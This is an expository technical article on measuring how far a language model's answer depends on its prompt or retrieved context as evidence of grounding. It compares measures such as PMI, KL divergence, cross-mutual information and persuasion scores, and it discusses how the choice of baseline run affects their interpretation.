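# How far a language model's answer depends on its prompt, as a measure of grounding

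## Dependence, support and correctness

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. Answering a question takes a few dozen or a few hundred of these rounds. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

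Many uses of language models involve a text besides the question, such as a contract, a set of medical notes or the top results of a search. The *context* is whatever the user or the system supplies for answering the question, including images. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages and places them in the prompt. RAG is attractive because a reader can check the answer against the passages. That check means what the reader thinks it does only if the answer is *grounded*, meaning that the context supports it and the model used the context to produce it.

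The second condition is the difficult one, because the next-token calculation doesn't separate the sources of an answer. The question, instructions and document all enter as preceding tokens, and the same weights (the numbers that training sets) process all of them. Suppose someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and attaches an encyclopedia passage that gives 1932. The passage raises the probability of "1932". But a model trained on plenty of text about the bridge will favour "1932" even without the passage, because of its *parametric memory*, which is what it can produce from its weights without the context. The wording of the prompt can also favour "1932". A question that begins "In which year of the 1930s" rules out most wrong answers, and in a multiple-choice test the position of an option can affect the choice. In every case the output is "1932", so the output alone doesn't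 show which influence produced it.

So researchers delete or alter the passage, or reword the question, and measure how much the output or its probability changes. This change is called *dependence*. A large change is not obviously good evidence of grounding.

### Three questions about one answer

Is the answer true? Does the context support it, in the sense of stating or implying it? Did the context change it?

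If the context contains an error, an answer can be supported by it and still be false. For example, if the passage about the bridge wrongly gives the year as 1923, the answer "1923" is fully supported but false. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, stress this distinction and illustrate it with a small test. They split model responses into single-fact sentences and counted the share that the context entails. When the prompt contained 20 true sentences about a topic, the context entailed 72.1% of what GPT-4o wrote. After they swapped names and places to make all 20 sentences false, the share was still 69.4%. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, also separate support from truth. They call a context sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it, whether or not that answer is correct.

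Support is a relation between the context and the answer, so anyone who has both texts can judge it without access to the model. This limits it as a measure of grounding, because a sentence that came from the model's memory gets full credit on an entailment score like the one Tao and colleagues use, provided the context happens to contain the same fact. Dependence is a property of the model's behaviour, and observing it requires at least two runs. The usual comparison is with a *no-context run*, in which the same model answers the same question without the context.

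### Four combinations of support and dependence

An internal memo gives 14 March as the closing date of a warehouse in Leeds. With the memo in its prompt, the model answers "14 March", a date it could otherwise produce only by luck. The answer is both supported by the memo and dependent on it. Because the date was never public, the model is very unlikely to have recalled it from training, so this is close to the strongest behavioural evidence for grounding.

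Most test questions are about public facts, though, and there the second combination occurs, in which the document supports an answer the model already knew. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of asking a model for the capital of Germany and providing a document that names Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document, but it would have given the same answer without it. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model produces the answer from memory and then attaches a source that agrees.

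Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models' claims came from memory rather than from the retrieved passages. They replaced a value in the passages, such as a date, with a false one and asked the model again. If it repeated the original value, they counted the claim as coming from memory. The share of such claims ranged from 1.2% for the smallest of their six models to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Automatic checkers that test whether a passage entails a claim did no better than chance at distinguishing these claims from those that followed the passages.

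The percentages need some caution because they vary with the choice of false date. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. The test therefore partly measures how the model treats an implausible edit, rather than where its original answer came from. Choosing better dates would not solve a second problem. When the passage and the model's memory agree, either may be enough to produce the answer. In that case, deleting the passage doesn't change the answer, even if the model had used it, so low dependence doesn't show whether the answer was grounded. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in the best detector they tried, which detects what the model knew but not whether it used that knowledge.

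The third combination is the most direct problem for dependence as a measure of grounding. Joren and colleagues give the example of the question "What country does Ali live in?" with a passage that places Ali in Paris. The answer "France" depends entirely on the passage, but the passage is insufficient by their definition because it does not settle whether this is Paris, France, or Paris, Texas. Misreadings also belong here. For example, a passage might give the year a museum added a wing, and the model might report it as the year the museum opened. Removing the passage changes the answer, so the no-context comparison shows strong dependence, but the answer is wrong because of the context.

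Retrieved text can also change whether a model answers at all. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) declined 100% without them and 18.6% with them. These figures include both questions where the context was sufficient to answer and questions where it was not, so only part of the drop is desirable. When the context was insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained.

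In the remaining combination, the answer neither depends on the document nor is supported by it. In another of Wallat and colleagues' examples, the document is about Berlin's night-life instead of Germany's capital. The model correctly answers "Berlin" with or without this document, which does not support the claim. Joren and colleagues found that strong models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, and they attribute most of this to answers the models could also give with no context. Some correct answers remained after they removed those questions. In one example, the question asks which role an actress had played in an earlier television series. The context identifies the actress but doesn't list her roles, so the model must get the role from memory. Such an answer doesn't fit any one of the four combinations, but each of its parts does, which is a reason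 to measure claim by claim where the material allows it.

### Wanted and unwanted sensitivity

Dependence counts towards grounding only if the answer depends on relevant information. Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a citation that reflects real use of its source. Altering the relevant information should change the answer or the way the model reaches it, and adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation. The same conditions apply to answers in general, which should change when the content of the evidence changes but not when the wording is paraphrased or an irrelevant sentence is added.

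Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, test both demands in one design. They took questions about scientific papers and prepared several versions of each document: a paraphrase, one with an irrelevant insertion, one without the necessary evidence, and one with a single decisive fact changed so that it supports a different answer. An untuned Qwen3-4B model answered 49.0% of questions correctly from the original documents and 48.7% from the paraphrases, so paraphrasing barely changed its accuracy. But when the decisive fact was changed, the model kept its old answer to 20.1% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and when the evidence was missing, it correctly abstained only 22.0% of the time.

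Then they trained the model further, with a larger model scoring its outputs token by token. Accuracy on paraphrases rose to 51.9%, but the share of old answers it kept when the evidence changed also rose, to 35.8%. A tester who looked only at paraphrases would have recorded an improvement. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) points out that a constant output would look perfectly stable. Stability under rewording is therefore useful only if the model's answers also change when the evidence changes.

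Average accuracy is also a poor instrument for detecting unwanted sensitivity. It can swing a good deal: *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), in a review of earlier work, reports a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat. The more troubling case is the one where it hardly moves. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 older open models eight multiple-choice benchmarks of factual knowledge and varied things that ought to be harmless: the order of the options, the order of the worked examples in the prompt, or the phrasing. They use the term *prompt multiplicity* for the situation in which prompt formats with similar overall accuracy yield different answers to individual questions. Their main measure is the *ambiguity* of a benchmark with $n$ questions:

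$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{i,j}\ \mathbb{1}\left[G(p^i(x_k)) \neq G(p^j(x_k))\right]$$

Here $G(p^i(x_k))$ is the option the model chooses for question $x_k$ under prompt format $p^i$, and the indicator equals 1 when two formats produce different choices. So $\alpha$ is the share of questions on which the model's choice differs between at least two formats.

Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Llama2-13B-Chat had an ambiguity of 60.5%, even though its accuracy barely varied, averaging 34.8% with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but about half the ambiguity, 31.0%. Ambiguity, $\alpha$, counts a question if even one format changes the answer, so it can only grow as a tester adds formats, and it is a poor measure of how *often* an answer flips. A second measure, self-consistency,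 is the probability that two randomly chosen formats yield the same choice. Counting a question as stable when this probability reaches 0.8, Ganesh and colleagues found that 15–20% of answers on Med-HALT and TruthfulQA (a benchmark built around common misconceptions) were stably correct, compared with accuracies of 25–30%.

If reordering the options flips a model's answer, then a flip after removing the document is weak evidence that the document's *content* was responsible, because the removal also shortened the prompt and changed its layout. A tester needs to know how much the answer changes under harmless edits before interpreting a comparison with a no-context run.

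Some of the measured fragility may come from edits that changed the meaning of the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues generated paraphrases automatically for some benchmarks and did not check that the meaning survived (shuffled options, as on Med-HALT, don't have this problem). *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used a stricter procedure for a decision-making task, with two judges screening every paraphrase, and found no statistically reliable shift across 262 matched prompts and four models. This is evidence against the view that any rewording disrupts a model's answers, though the paper limits the finding to the rewrites it tested. But it compared overall rates, which Ganesh and colleagues found can stay steady even when individual answers change.

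Irrelevant text raises a related problem. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, had five open models fill the blank in 360 sentence templates with a masculine or a feminine pronoun. One template was "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair", which doesn't indicate the mechanic's gender. They tested the templates in five settings. One had no added sentence. In two, a preceding sentence used a feminine or a masculine pronoun for the *customer*, and in the other two, the preceding sentence was unrelated and contained no pronoun.

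The customer's pronoun shifted the choice of pronoun for the mechanic in all five models, and in most of them it predicted that choice better than any other feature Kumar and colleagues examined, including cultural stereotypes. To check whether the models simply repeat the last pronoun, Kumar and colleagues tested whether a fixed tendency, merely shifted by the added sentence, could account for the answers. It could not in 19% of template pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B, and in up to 52% for Phi-4. These fractions depended heavily on the order in which the prompt listed the two pronouns. There is no human baseline, so it is unknown how far people would show the same effect.

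The task has no right answer, and a small cue can change the choice when there is no evidence, which limits what we can learn from it about grounding. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether an unrelated pronoun would override a document that plainly gave the mechanic's gender. Still, their result fits the third combination well, because the surrounding text changes the answer without supporting it.

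With retrieval, a question's wording can also change the answer by changing which documents the search returns. Ganesh and colleagues found that the questions with unstable answers under RAG were those whose paraphrases retrieved different documents. *Position: Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) similarly reports that, after a paraphrase, GPT-5.4 cited a different set of websites for 83.3% of query pairs and Gemini-3-flash did so for all of them. These figures count any difference between the two sets, however slight. A model may follow its passages perfectly and still give different answers to two users who phrase the same question differently, so a test of grounding has to hold the passages fixed while it varies the wording.

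### Two senses of "faithfulness"

Much of this literature discusses these matters as faithfulness, a word with two meanings. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes both. In older work on text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it. In work on reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's prediction. A summary that its source supports is faithful in the first sense, however the model produced it. In the second sense, even a fluent, sensible and true explanation is unfaithful if something else drove the answer.

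Neither usage of "faithfulness" is precise. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define it as alignment with "the ground truth or source material". This combines truth with support, so if the prompt contains a false document, an answer that repeats it would match the source material but not the ground truth. For explanations, *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) separates "explanatory" faithfulness, where the explanation reflects how the model decided, from "causal" faithfulness, where the prediction must also depend on the reasoning the model wrote out first. Because nobody can observe the decision process directly, researchers use proxies with different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks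 and models.

From here on, we use *support* to mean agreement between an answer and its context. Following Wallat and colleagues, we use *faithful* to describe citations. A citation is faithful if its source supports the statement and influenced it. When we use *faithful* in the sense that applies to explanations, we will name the explanation.

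## How dependence is calculated

Suppose a model is asked, "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?" With nothing else in the prompt, it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "Rome" 0.02 and everything else 0.08. Adding a passage that places the tower in Rome changes the probabilities to 0.25 for "Paris", 0.70 for "Rome" and 0.05 for the rest. (The numbers are invented, and each city counts as a single token.) The model's most likely answer is now "Rome". Several measures can express this change as a number, and a change that is large by one measure may be small by another.

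### Scoring one answer

The most direct measure takes a single answer $y$ and subtracts its log-probability without the context from its log-probability with it:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y;c\mid x)=\log p(y\mid x,c)-\log p(y\mid x)$$

$x$ is the question, $c$ is the context, and PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. With natural logarithms, scores are in nats, and a score of one nat means the context multiplied the answer's probability by about 2.7. "Rome" scores log(0.70/0.02), about 3.56, because the passage made it 35 times as likely. "Paris" scores −1.28 because the passage made it less likely.

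Church and Hanks brought PMI into the study of language in 1990 as a way to find related words. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) cites their finding that the verb "drink" has high mutual information with the object "coffee", since the two occur together far more often than they would by chance. A measure of dependence uses a context and an answer instead of two words, and a model's probabilities instead of counts from a corpus.

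PMI can be positive or negative, so it matters which answer the tester scores. A tester who scores the model's new answer gets 3.56 and concludes that the passage had a strong influence, while one who scores the true answer gets −1.28 and concludes that it did harm. *LLM Microscope* (2025) scores the correct answer, and its "contextual log-likelihood gain" is positive when a context makes that answer more likely. This is a sensible measure for a search system, but it combines dependence with truth, so a model that follows a false passage exactly as instructed gets a negative gain.

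Suppose instead that the passage correctly names Paris, and the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.90 to 0.98. The score is log(0.98/0.90), or 0.09, which is close to zero even though the passage fully supports the answer and the model may well have used it. A probability cannot exceed 1, so PMI cannot exceed $-\log p(y\mid x)$, which is 0.11 for "Paris" and 3.91 for "Rome". An answer can therefore score high only if it was unlikely without the passage.

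For an answer of several tokens, the usual measure is the mean over tokens, the *likelihood gap*. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) calculates it token by token. Let $\ell_t(c)$ be the log-probability of the answer's $t$-th token, given the question, the context $c$ and the earlier tokens of the answer. For an answer of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{gap}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(\ell_t(c)-\ell_t(\varnothing)\bigr)$$

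where $\varnothing$ is an empty context. The answer stays fixed, and the model scores it twice. A companion measure removes one chunk of the context at a time and keeps the largest fall. With $c_{-k}$ for the context without its $k$-th chunk, it is

$$\mathrm{drop}=\max_k\ \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(\ell_t(c)-\ell_t(c_{-k})\bigr)$$

Averaging the gap over all tokens lowers the score when the passage affects only a few of them. If the model answers "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." in seven tokens, and the passage affects only "Rome", with a gap of 3.56, the average is 3.56/7, or about 0.51. A wordier answer making the same claim would score lower. Summing over tokens avoids this, but the sum tends to grow with the length of the answer, so neither version is reliable for comparing a short answer with a long one.

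Both runs also see the earlier words of the answer, which may already carry information from the context. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) shows this for models that describe images. Once a caption has mentioned enough of the scene, "kitchen" is likely from the text alone, and removing the image hardly changes its probability. After about 30 tokens, the models it tested behaved on average almost as if they had no image. This is partly because the models do use the image less as the caption goes on, since more of the invented details appear late. It is also partly because the method counts the image's influence at the early word, and not again at the later words that follow from it.

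These formulas need token probabilities, which a tester who can only send prompts may not have. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, asked language models to estimate the two probabilities in PMI. One of their datasets comes from a word-association experiment in which 94% of people responded to "shove" with "push", a word that made up only 0.05% of all responses, so the true PMI is 7.54. Their best methods reached a rank correlation of up to 0.78 with the human-derived values. On two of the three datasets, the main obstacle was estimating the base rate $p(y)$, which corresponds to the no-context run. However, the technique estimates how people respond, not how far the model's own answer depends on a passage. To measure that without token probabilities, a tester would have to sample many answers in each condition and count how often each one appears.

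### Scoring the whole distribution

PMI ignores what happens to the answers that nobody chose to score. The alternative is to compare the full next-token distribution with the context, $P$, to the one without it, $Q$. The most common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Each logarithm is the PMI of one token, so KL is the average PMI, weighted by the with-context probabilities. *Adaptive Guidance for Retrieval-Augmented Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this identity to measure the influence of retrieved text. For the Rome passage, KL is 0.70 × 3.56 − 0.25 × 1.28 − 0.05 × 0.47, or about 2.15. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping them here gives 1.12.

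*Adaptive Guidance* describes this quantity as a signal of how useful the context is. "Influence" would be a better word, because the false passage scores 2.15 in the example and a true one scores close to zero.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) removes the asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

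It is always finite and lies between 0 and log 2 (about 0.69), properties for which *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) chose it. The Hellinger distance is also symmetric and runs from 0 to 1:

$$H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_v\left(\sqrt{P(v)}-\sqrt{Q(v)}\right)^2}$$

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) calculates a "prompt dependency measure" at each token of a description, with and without the image.

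The table shows the results of all of these for both passages. The results for the passage that names Paris depend on the assumption that the probabilities of "Rome" and the other answers fall by the same factor, to 0.004 and 0.016.

| Measure | Passage places the tower in Rome | Passage places it in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| PMI of "Rome" | 3.56 | −1.61 |
| PMI of "Paris" | −1.28 | 0.09 |
| KL, with context against without | 2.15 | 0.05 |
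| JSD | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.59 | 0.13 |

All three divergences take the whole distribution into account, but they remain small for the passage that agrees with the model because little about the output changed.

The divergences can also rank two changes differently. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a small KL divergence forces a small Hellinger distance. A small Hellinger distance, however, can occur with a large KL divergence. If a passage raises one token's probability from one in a billion to 0.02 and otherwise leaves the distribution alone, KL is about 0.32 and the Hellinger distance is 0.10. That KL is six times the value for the passage that names Paris, while the Hellinger distance is slightly below that passage's 0.13. KL gives great weight to a token that was almost impossible before,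 which makes sense if the token is a name found only in the document, but much less sense if it is a stray formatting mark copied from it.

*Multi-Modal Hallucination Control* reports a related problem with the Hellinger version of its measure, which relies on a large number of irrelevant tokens. Style can also distort the measurement. If a passage makes the model begin with "The" instead of "Paris", the first-token distribution changes a great deal even though the answer stays the same.

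Whether to score the answer or the distribution depends on what the tester wants to know. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, chose KL divergence because a text usually has many plausible continuations, and the probability of the one that occurred gives little information about the others. But they also suggest that for model-generated text, a score that depends on the generated token may be more suitable. A test of grounding is meant to explain a particular answer, so it makes sense to start with that answer's score. KL divergence is never negative, so it cannot show whether the context pushed the model towards that answer or away from it.

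*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) proposes a signed score that still uses the whole distribution. The tester chooses a target distribution, and the "targeted persuasion score" compares the model's distance from that target without the context and with it. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, with each move multiplied by a specified weight. If every move between different answers has a weight of 1, and the target is certainty in "Rome", the Rome passage reduces the distance from 0.98 to 0.30. If the target is certainty in "Paris", the same passage increases it from 0.10 to 0.75.

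### Cross-mutual information in machine translation

Before these measures became common in work on question answering, researchers in machine translation had met most of the practical problems with them. Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, wanted to know which languages are hard to translate. The standard score, BLEU, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference, so it can't fairly compare translations into different languages. They proposed *cross-mutual information* (XMI) instead:

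$$\mathrm{XMI}(S\to T)=H_{q_{\mathrm{LM}}}(T)-H_{q_{\mathrm{MT}}}(T\mid S)$$

$H$ is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct sentence. The first term comes from a language model $q_{\mathrm{LM}}$ that uses only the target-language text, and the second from a translation model $q_{\mathrm{MT}}$ that also uses the source sentence. The difference measures how much the source sentence helps predict the translation.

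Bugliarello and colleagues trained 40 systems on proceedings of the European Parliament, translating 20 languages into English and English into each of them. Their Finnish results show how the subtraction corrects for a target language that is hard to predict. BLEU was 38.2 from Finnish into English and 30.5 from English into Finnish. However, the English source made the Finnish sentence easier to predict by 98.0 bits, while the Finnish source made the English sentence easier to predict by 92.1 bits. Finnish is harder to predict whatever the source, probably because its nouns and verbs have so many forms.

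XMI compares two separately trained models, a translation model and a language model. True mutual information would instead compare the translation model with its own average over all possible source sentences. Bugliarello and colleagues point out that there may be no distribution of source sentences for which the language model equals that average. If the language model is poor, the first term grows and XMI rises, even though the source sentence is no more informative. They limited this by giving the language model the same architecture as the translation system's decoder, the part that produces the output text.

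Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, moved the idea closer to the problem of grounding. Their systems translate a sentence with the preceding sentences as context, which is sometimes necessary. In "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb", the German for "it" has to be "sie", because the German word for church is feminine, and only the previous sentence shows that. A system can accept such context and still ignore it. Their measure, *conditional* cross-mutual information (CXMI), keeps the source sentence $X$ in both runs and adds the context $C$ to one:

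$$\mathrm{CXMI}(C\to Y\mid X)=H_q(Y\mid X)-H_q(Y\mid X,C)\approx\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\frac{q(y^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)},C^{(i)})}{q(y^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})}$$

The sum runs over $N$ sentences in a test set, and both probabilities come from a single model $q$. If they came from two models, a difference between them could be due to architecture, training or random seeds. Fernandes and colleagues trained one model on inputs with a randomly varying number of preceding sentences, so that it learned to translate with and without them. Modern language models accept almost any prompt, so a tester can always use the same weights for both runs, but the model may have seen one kind of input less often in training.

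The first preceding sentence added raised CXMI the most. Further sentences added less, and some on the source side reduced it. Fernandes and colleagues also checked the measure against pairs of translations in which only one fits the context. They recorded whether context turned a wrong choice into a right one, and correlated that with the CXMI of each example. The correlation was about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice in French. So the measure tracks this kind of context use, but loosely. The correlation could not be perfect, because context can raise a translation's probability a good deal without changing which of the two is more probable.

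CXMI averages over a whole test set, where a handful of words that need context can disappear among thousands that don't. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) therefore defines a pointwise version for a single sentence or word:

$$\mathrm{P\text{-}CXMI}(y,x,C)=-\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x,C)}$$

This is the PMI formula again. For a whole sentence, PMI is the sum of the tokens' contributions, and dividing that sum by the number of tokens gives the likelihood gap.

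The paper calculated P-CXMI for every word in translations of TED talks from English into 14 languages, then examined the highest-scoring words. Some had to repeat an earlier choice of word. Others marked politeness, as with the French "votre", were gendered pronouns, or supplied something that English leaves out, such as the missing verb in "I don't". Verb forms made up another group, which earlier test sets had largely overlooked. Spanish, for example, has six forms for the past tense where English has one, and the surrounding text helps decide between them. This is good evidence that a high score for a single word tends to mark a real need for context. However, the scored text was the human translation, so a high P-CXMI shows that context made the right word more likely. To find out whether a model's own answer depends on its context, the tester has to score that answer, including its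 errors.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

How far a passage moves a model depends on the passage and also on what the question is about. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, separate these with two scores. The *persuasion score* belongs to one context $c$ and one question $x$ about a particular person, place or thing:

$$\psi(c,x)=\sum_a p(a\mid c,x)\log\frac{p(a\mid c,x)}{p(a\mid x)}$$

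This is the KL divergence over possible answers $a$. The *susceptibility score* belongs to the question alone, and averages persuasion over contexts:

$$\chi(x)=\sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,x)$$

The dependence score for a question equals the mutual information between context and answer for that question. A score of zero means no context in the set affects the answer. The maximum score is the entropy of the answer, which measures its total uncertainty, and the score reaches this maximum when the context fully determines the answer.

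The reference distribution $p(a\mid x)$ is the average of the model's answer distributions over the sampled contexts, not the distribution from a no-context run. The mutual-information identity holds because of this choice. Suppose the set contains just the two Eiffel Tower passages, equally weighted. The average distribution then gives "Paris" 0.615 and "Rome" 0.352. Measured against this average, the persuasion score is 0.28 for the Rome passage and 0.43 for the Paris passage, and susceptibility is 0.35. Measured against a no-context run, the order is reversed, with 2.15 for the Rome passage and 0.05 for the Paris passage. Both pairs of scores are correct, but the first measures how much each passage stands out from the others in the set, while the second measures how much each passage changes what the model would have answered without it.

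Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as "capital of" or "official language of", from a knowledge graph (a database of facts about named things). For each relation, they collected 50 real names, such as "Adele", and 50 invented ones, such as "Udo König". They also wrote 600 one-sentence contexts per relation, some plain, some emphatic and some negated. They tested six models from Pythia, an open family ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They expected the contexts to change a model's answers less for names it had learned in training.

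For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, susceptibility was significantly lower for real names in 73 of the 122 relations for open questions and in 61 for yes-or-no questions. Among the real names, susceptibility also fell as the name and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, with a rank correlation of −0.23. The direction of these results fits the hypothesis, but the correlation is weak, and two fifths to a half of the relations showed no significant effect. Du and colleagues think the model may have known little about the real names in many of those relations, and their follow-up analysis gives this some support.

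Each name appears in only six of the 600 context sentences, and all 600 count equally. The susceptibility of "Slovenia" therefore mostly reflects how the model responds to sentences about the capitals of other places. A model should ignore such sentences, so low susceptibility is partly desirable. Models do distinguish between sentences that mention the name and those that don't. For open questions, sentences that mentioned the name had significantly higher persuasion scores in 95–100% of relations, depending on the model.

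As a check on the persuasion score, Du and colleagues asked whether contexts that brought the model round to their answer scored higher than contexts that left it unmoved. They did in 59% of relations for open questions, but only 34% for yes-no questions. One suspected cause is that words such as "not" or "definitely" push a model towards "no" or "yes" regardless of the fact at issue. Another weakness is that Du and colleagues used the probabilities of the next token as a stand-in for whole answers. If the remembered answer and the answer in the context begin with the same token, the score can miss a complete change of mind. (A simpler count, the memorization ratio, asks how often the model keeps its original answer when the context contradicts it.)

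### Choosing the comparison run

Every formula above subtracts a baseline, and the choice of baseline is often the most important decision. The usual choice is a run with no context, because it is easy to set up. Comparing against it shows whether adding this material, in this form, changed the output. But removing a document also shortens the prompt, moves the question, and may leave an instruction to use a passage that is no longer there.

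In *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) took a system trained to translate single English sentences into German and gave it the five preceding sentences as well. Its BLEU score fell from 23.2 to 3.5, and CXMI was −2.10. The system had never seen inputs in this form, so it would be naive to read the drop as enormous dependence on context.

One remedy is to replace the context with irrelevant text of the same length, which tests whether the content mattered. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) ran both comparisons on questions about Bangladeshi law. For Llama-3.2-3B answering in Bangla, the estimated gain specific to the retrieved context was +8.1 against no context and +2.9 against irrelevant legal sections of matching length. With keyword search alone, the gain fell from +5.9 to +0.7. The matching needs care. In the first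 version of the test, the irrelevant sections were only about a quarter as long as the retrieved ones, so the researchers rebuilt them to a median of 2,000 characters, against 2,002 for the retrieved sections. Because they added this version after settling their protocol, they treat it as a check on the main result.

Irrelevant text can do harm, so a large difference may mean only that the replacement was disruptive. Mohammed and Niculae compared the true preceding sentences with random tokens from the model's vocabulary. In a system that joins the context to the sentence being translated, CXMI for English to German was +0.014 with the true context and −0.320 with the random tokens. BLEU was 23.3 with the true context, 20.2 with random tokens and 23.4 with no context. Nearly all of the difference is damage from the random tokens, and the true context helped very little on average. Mohammed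 and Niculae conclude that the system uses the correct context, but the better evidence for this is a test of German pronouns, where context raised the system's accuracy from 45% to 58%. A second system, which processes the context in separate components, had a CXMI of −0.002 with both kinds of context, and its pronoun accuracy stayed at 43%.

Their broken system had a CXMI of −2.10 with the true context and −2.98 with random tokens, a larger difference than in the system that worked. A tester therefore learns little from comparing true with random context unless they also know how the model performs without either.

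A tester can also alter one property of the context at a time instead of removing all of it. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* with an LSTM, a kind of network that preceded today's language models. When they cut the context to its most recent part, the model's predictions were nearly as good with about 200 tokens as with the full context. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had little effect on the predictions, but replacing those words with a random stretch of other text made the predictions worse. The model was therefore using which words appeared there but made little use of their order. Both tests were needed, because the shuffling result alone might suggest that the model ignored those words, and the replacement result alone might suggest that it used their order.

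Khandelwal and colleagues also controlled for how many words they deleted. Deleting all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs beyond the last five tokens raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts, by about 65%. Deleting the same number of words at random raised it by 17%. Deleting only the other words, such as prepositions and articles, raised it by about 15%, roughly the same as random deletion. They add that their model had never trained on such damaged text, so the measured increases are upper bounds on how much the missing information helped its predictions.

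Cífka and Liutkus turned truncation into a systematic method called *context-length probing*. They let the model predict the next token from the last $k$ tokens only, for every $k$ up to 1,023, and compare each prediction $P_k$ with the one from the longest context:

$$D(k)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{k_{\max}}\,\|\,P_k)$$

A token's *differential importance score* is the reduction in $D$ when that token is added to the context. In a passage from a novel in which an owl swoops through a dining-room window, the prediction of "birds" after "mortally afraid of" changes sharply when the context extends back far enough to include "owl" and "swoop". The score measures only what a word adds to the text between it and the prediction, so the first of two mentions of the same fact may score zero.

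Across eight English documents and three models, most of the improvement in prediction came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens, but predictions of proper nouns kept improving with longer contexts. Cífka and Liutkus argue that the truncated inputs are fair because developers train such models on chunks of text that begin at arbitrary points. This is convincing for GPT-2 and GPT-J, the models they used, when they continue ordinary prose. It is less convincing for a chat model whose prompt introduces a document but doesn't include it.

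A tester can also skip the no-context run and compare two contexts. *LLM Microscope* does this with "contextual relative utility", which measures whether one context helps the model produce the correct answer more than another does. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.98 with the true passage and 0.25 with the false one. The difference in log-probability is 1.37, compared with 0.09 between the true passage and no passage. The model evidently responds to what passages contain, even on a question it can answer without them. But it may have responded only when a passage contradicted the answer it would otherwise have given, so this comparison doesn't show whether it used the true passage.

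### Scores from different models

This makes it risky to rank models by their dependence scores. Suppose two models both give "Rome" a probability of 0.70 after reading the false passage, but without the passage one gives it 0.02 and the other 0.0002. Their PMI scores are 3.56 and 8.16, even though both models would rarely answer "Rome" without the passage and do so equally often with it. The gap between the scores comes entirely from the difference between the two small probabilities.

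If a model already gives an answer a high probability without the context, adding the context can't raise that probability much. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of techniques for making models use their context, found that some fine-tuned Qwen models did especially badly on a score based on changes in probability. It suggests that fine-tuning had raised the answer's probability without context, which left less room for an increase. If so, the low scores don't show that the models had become worse at using context.

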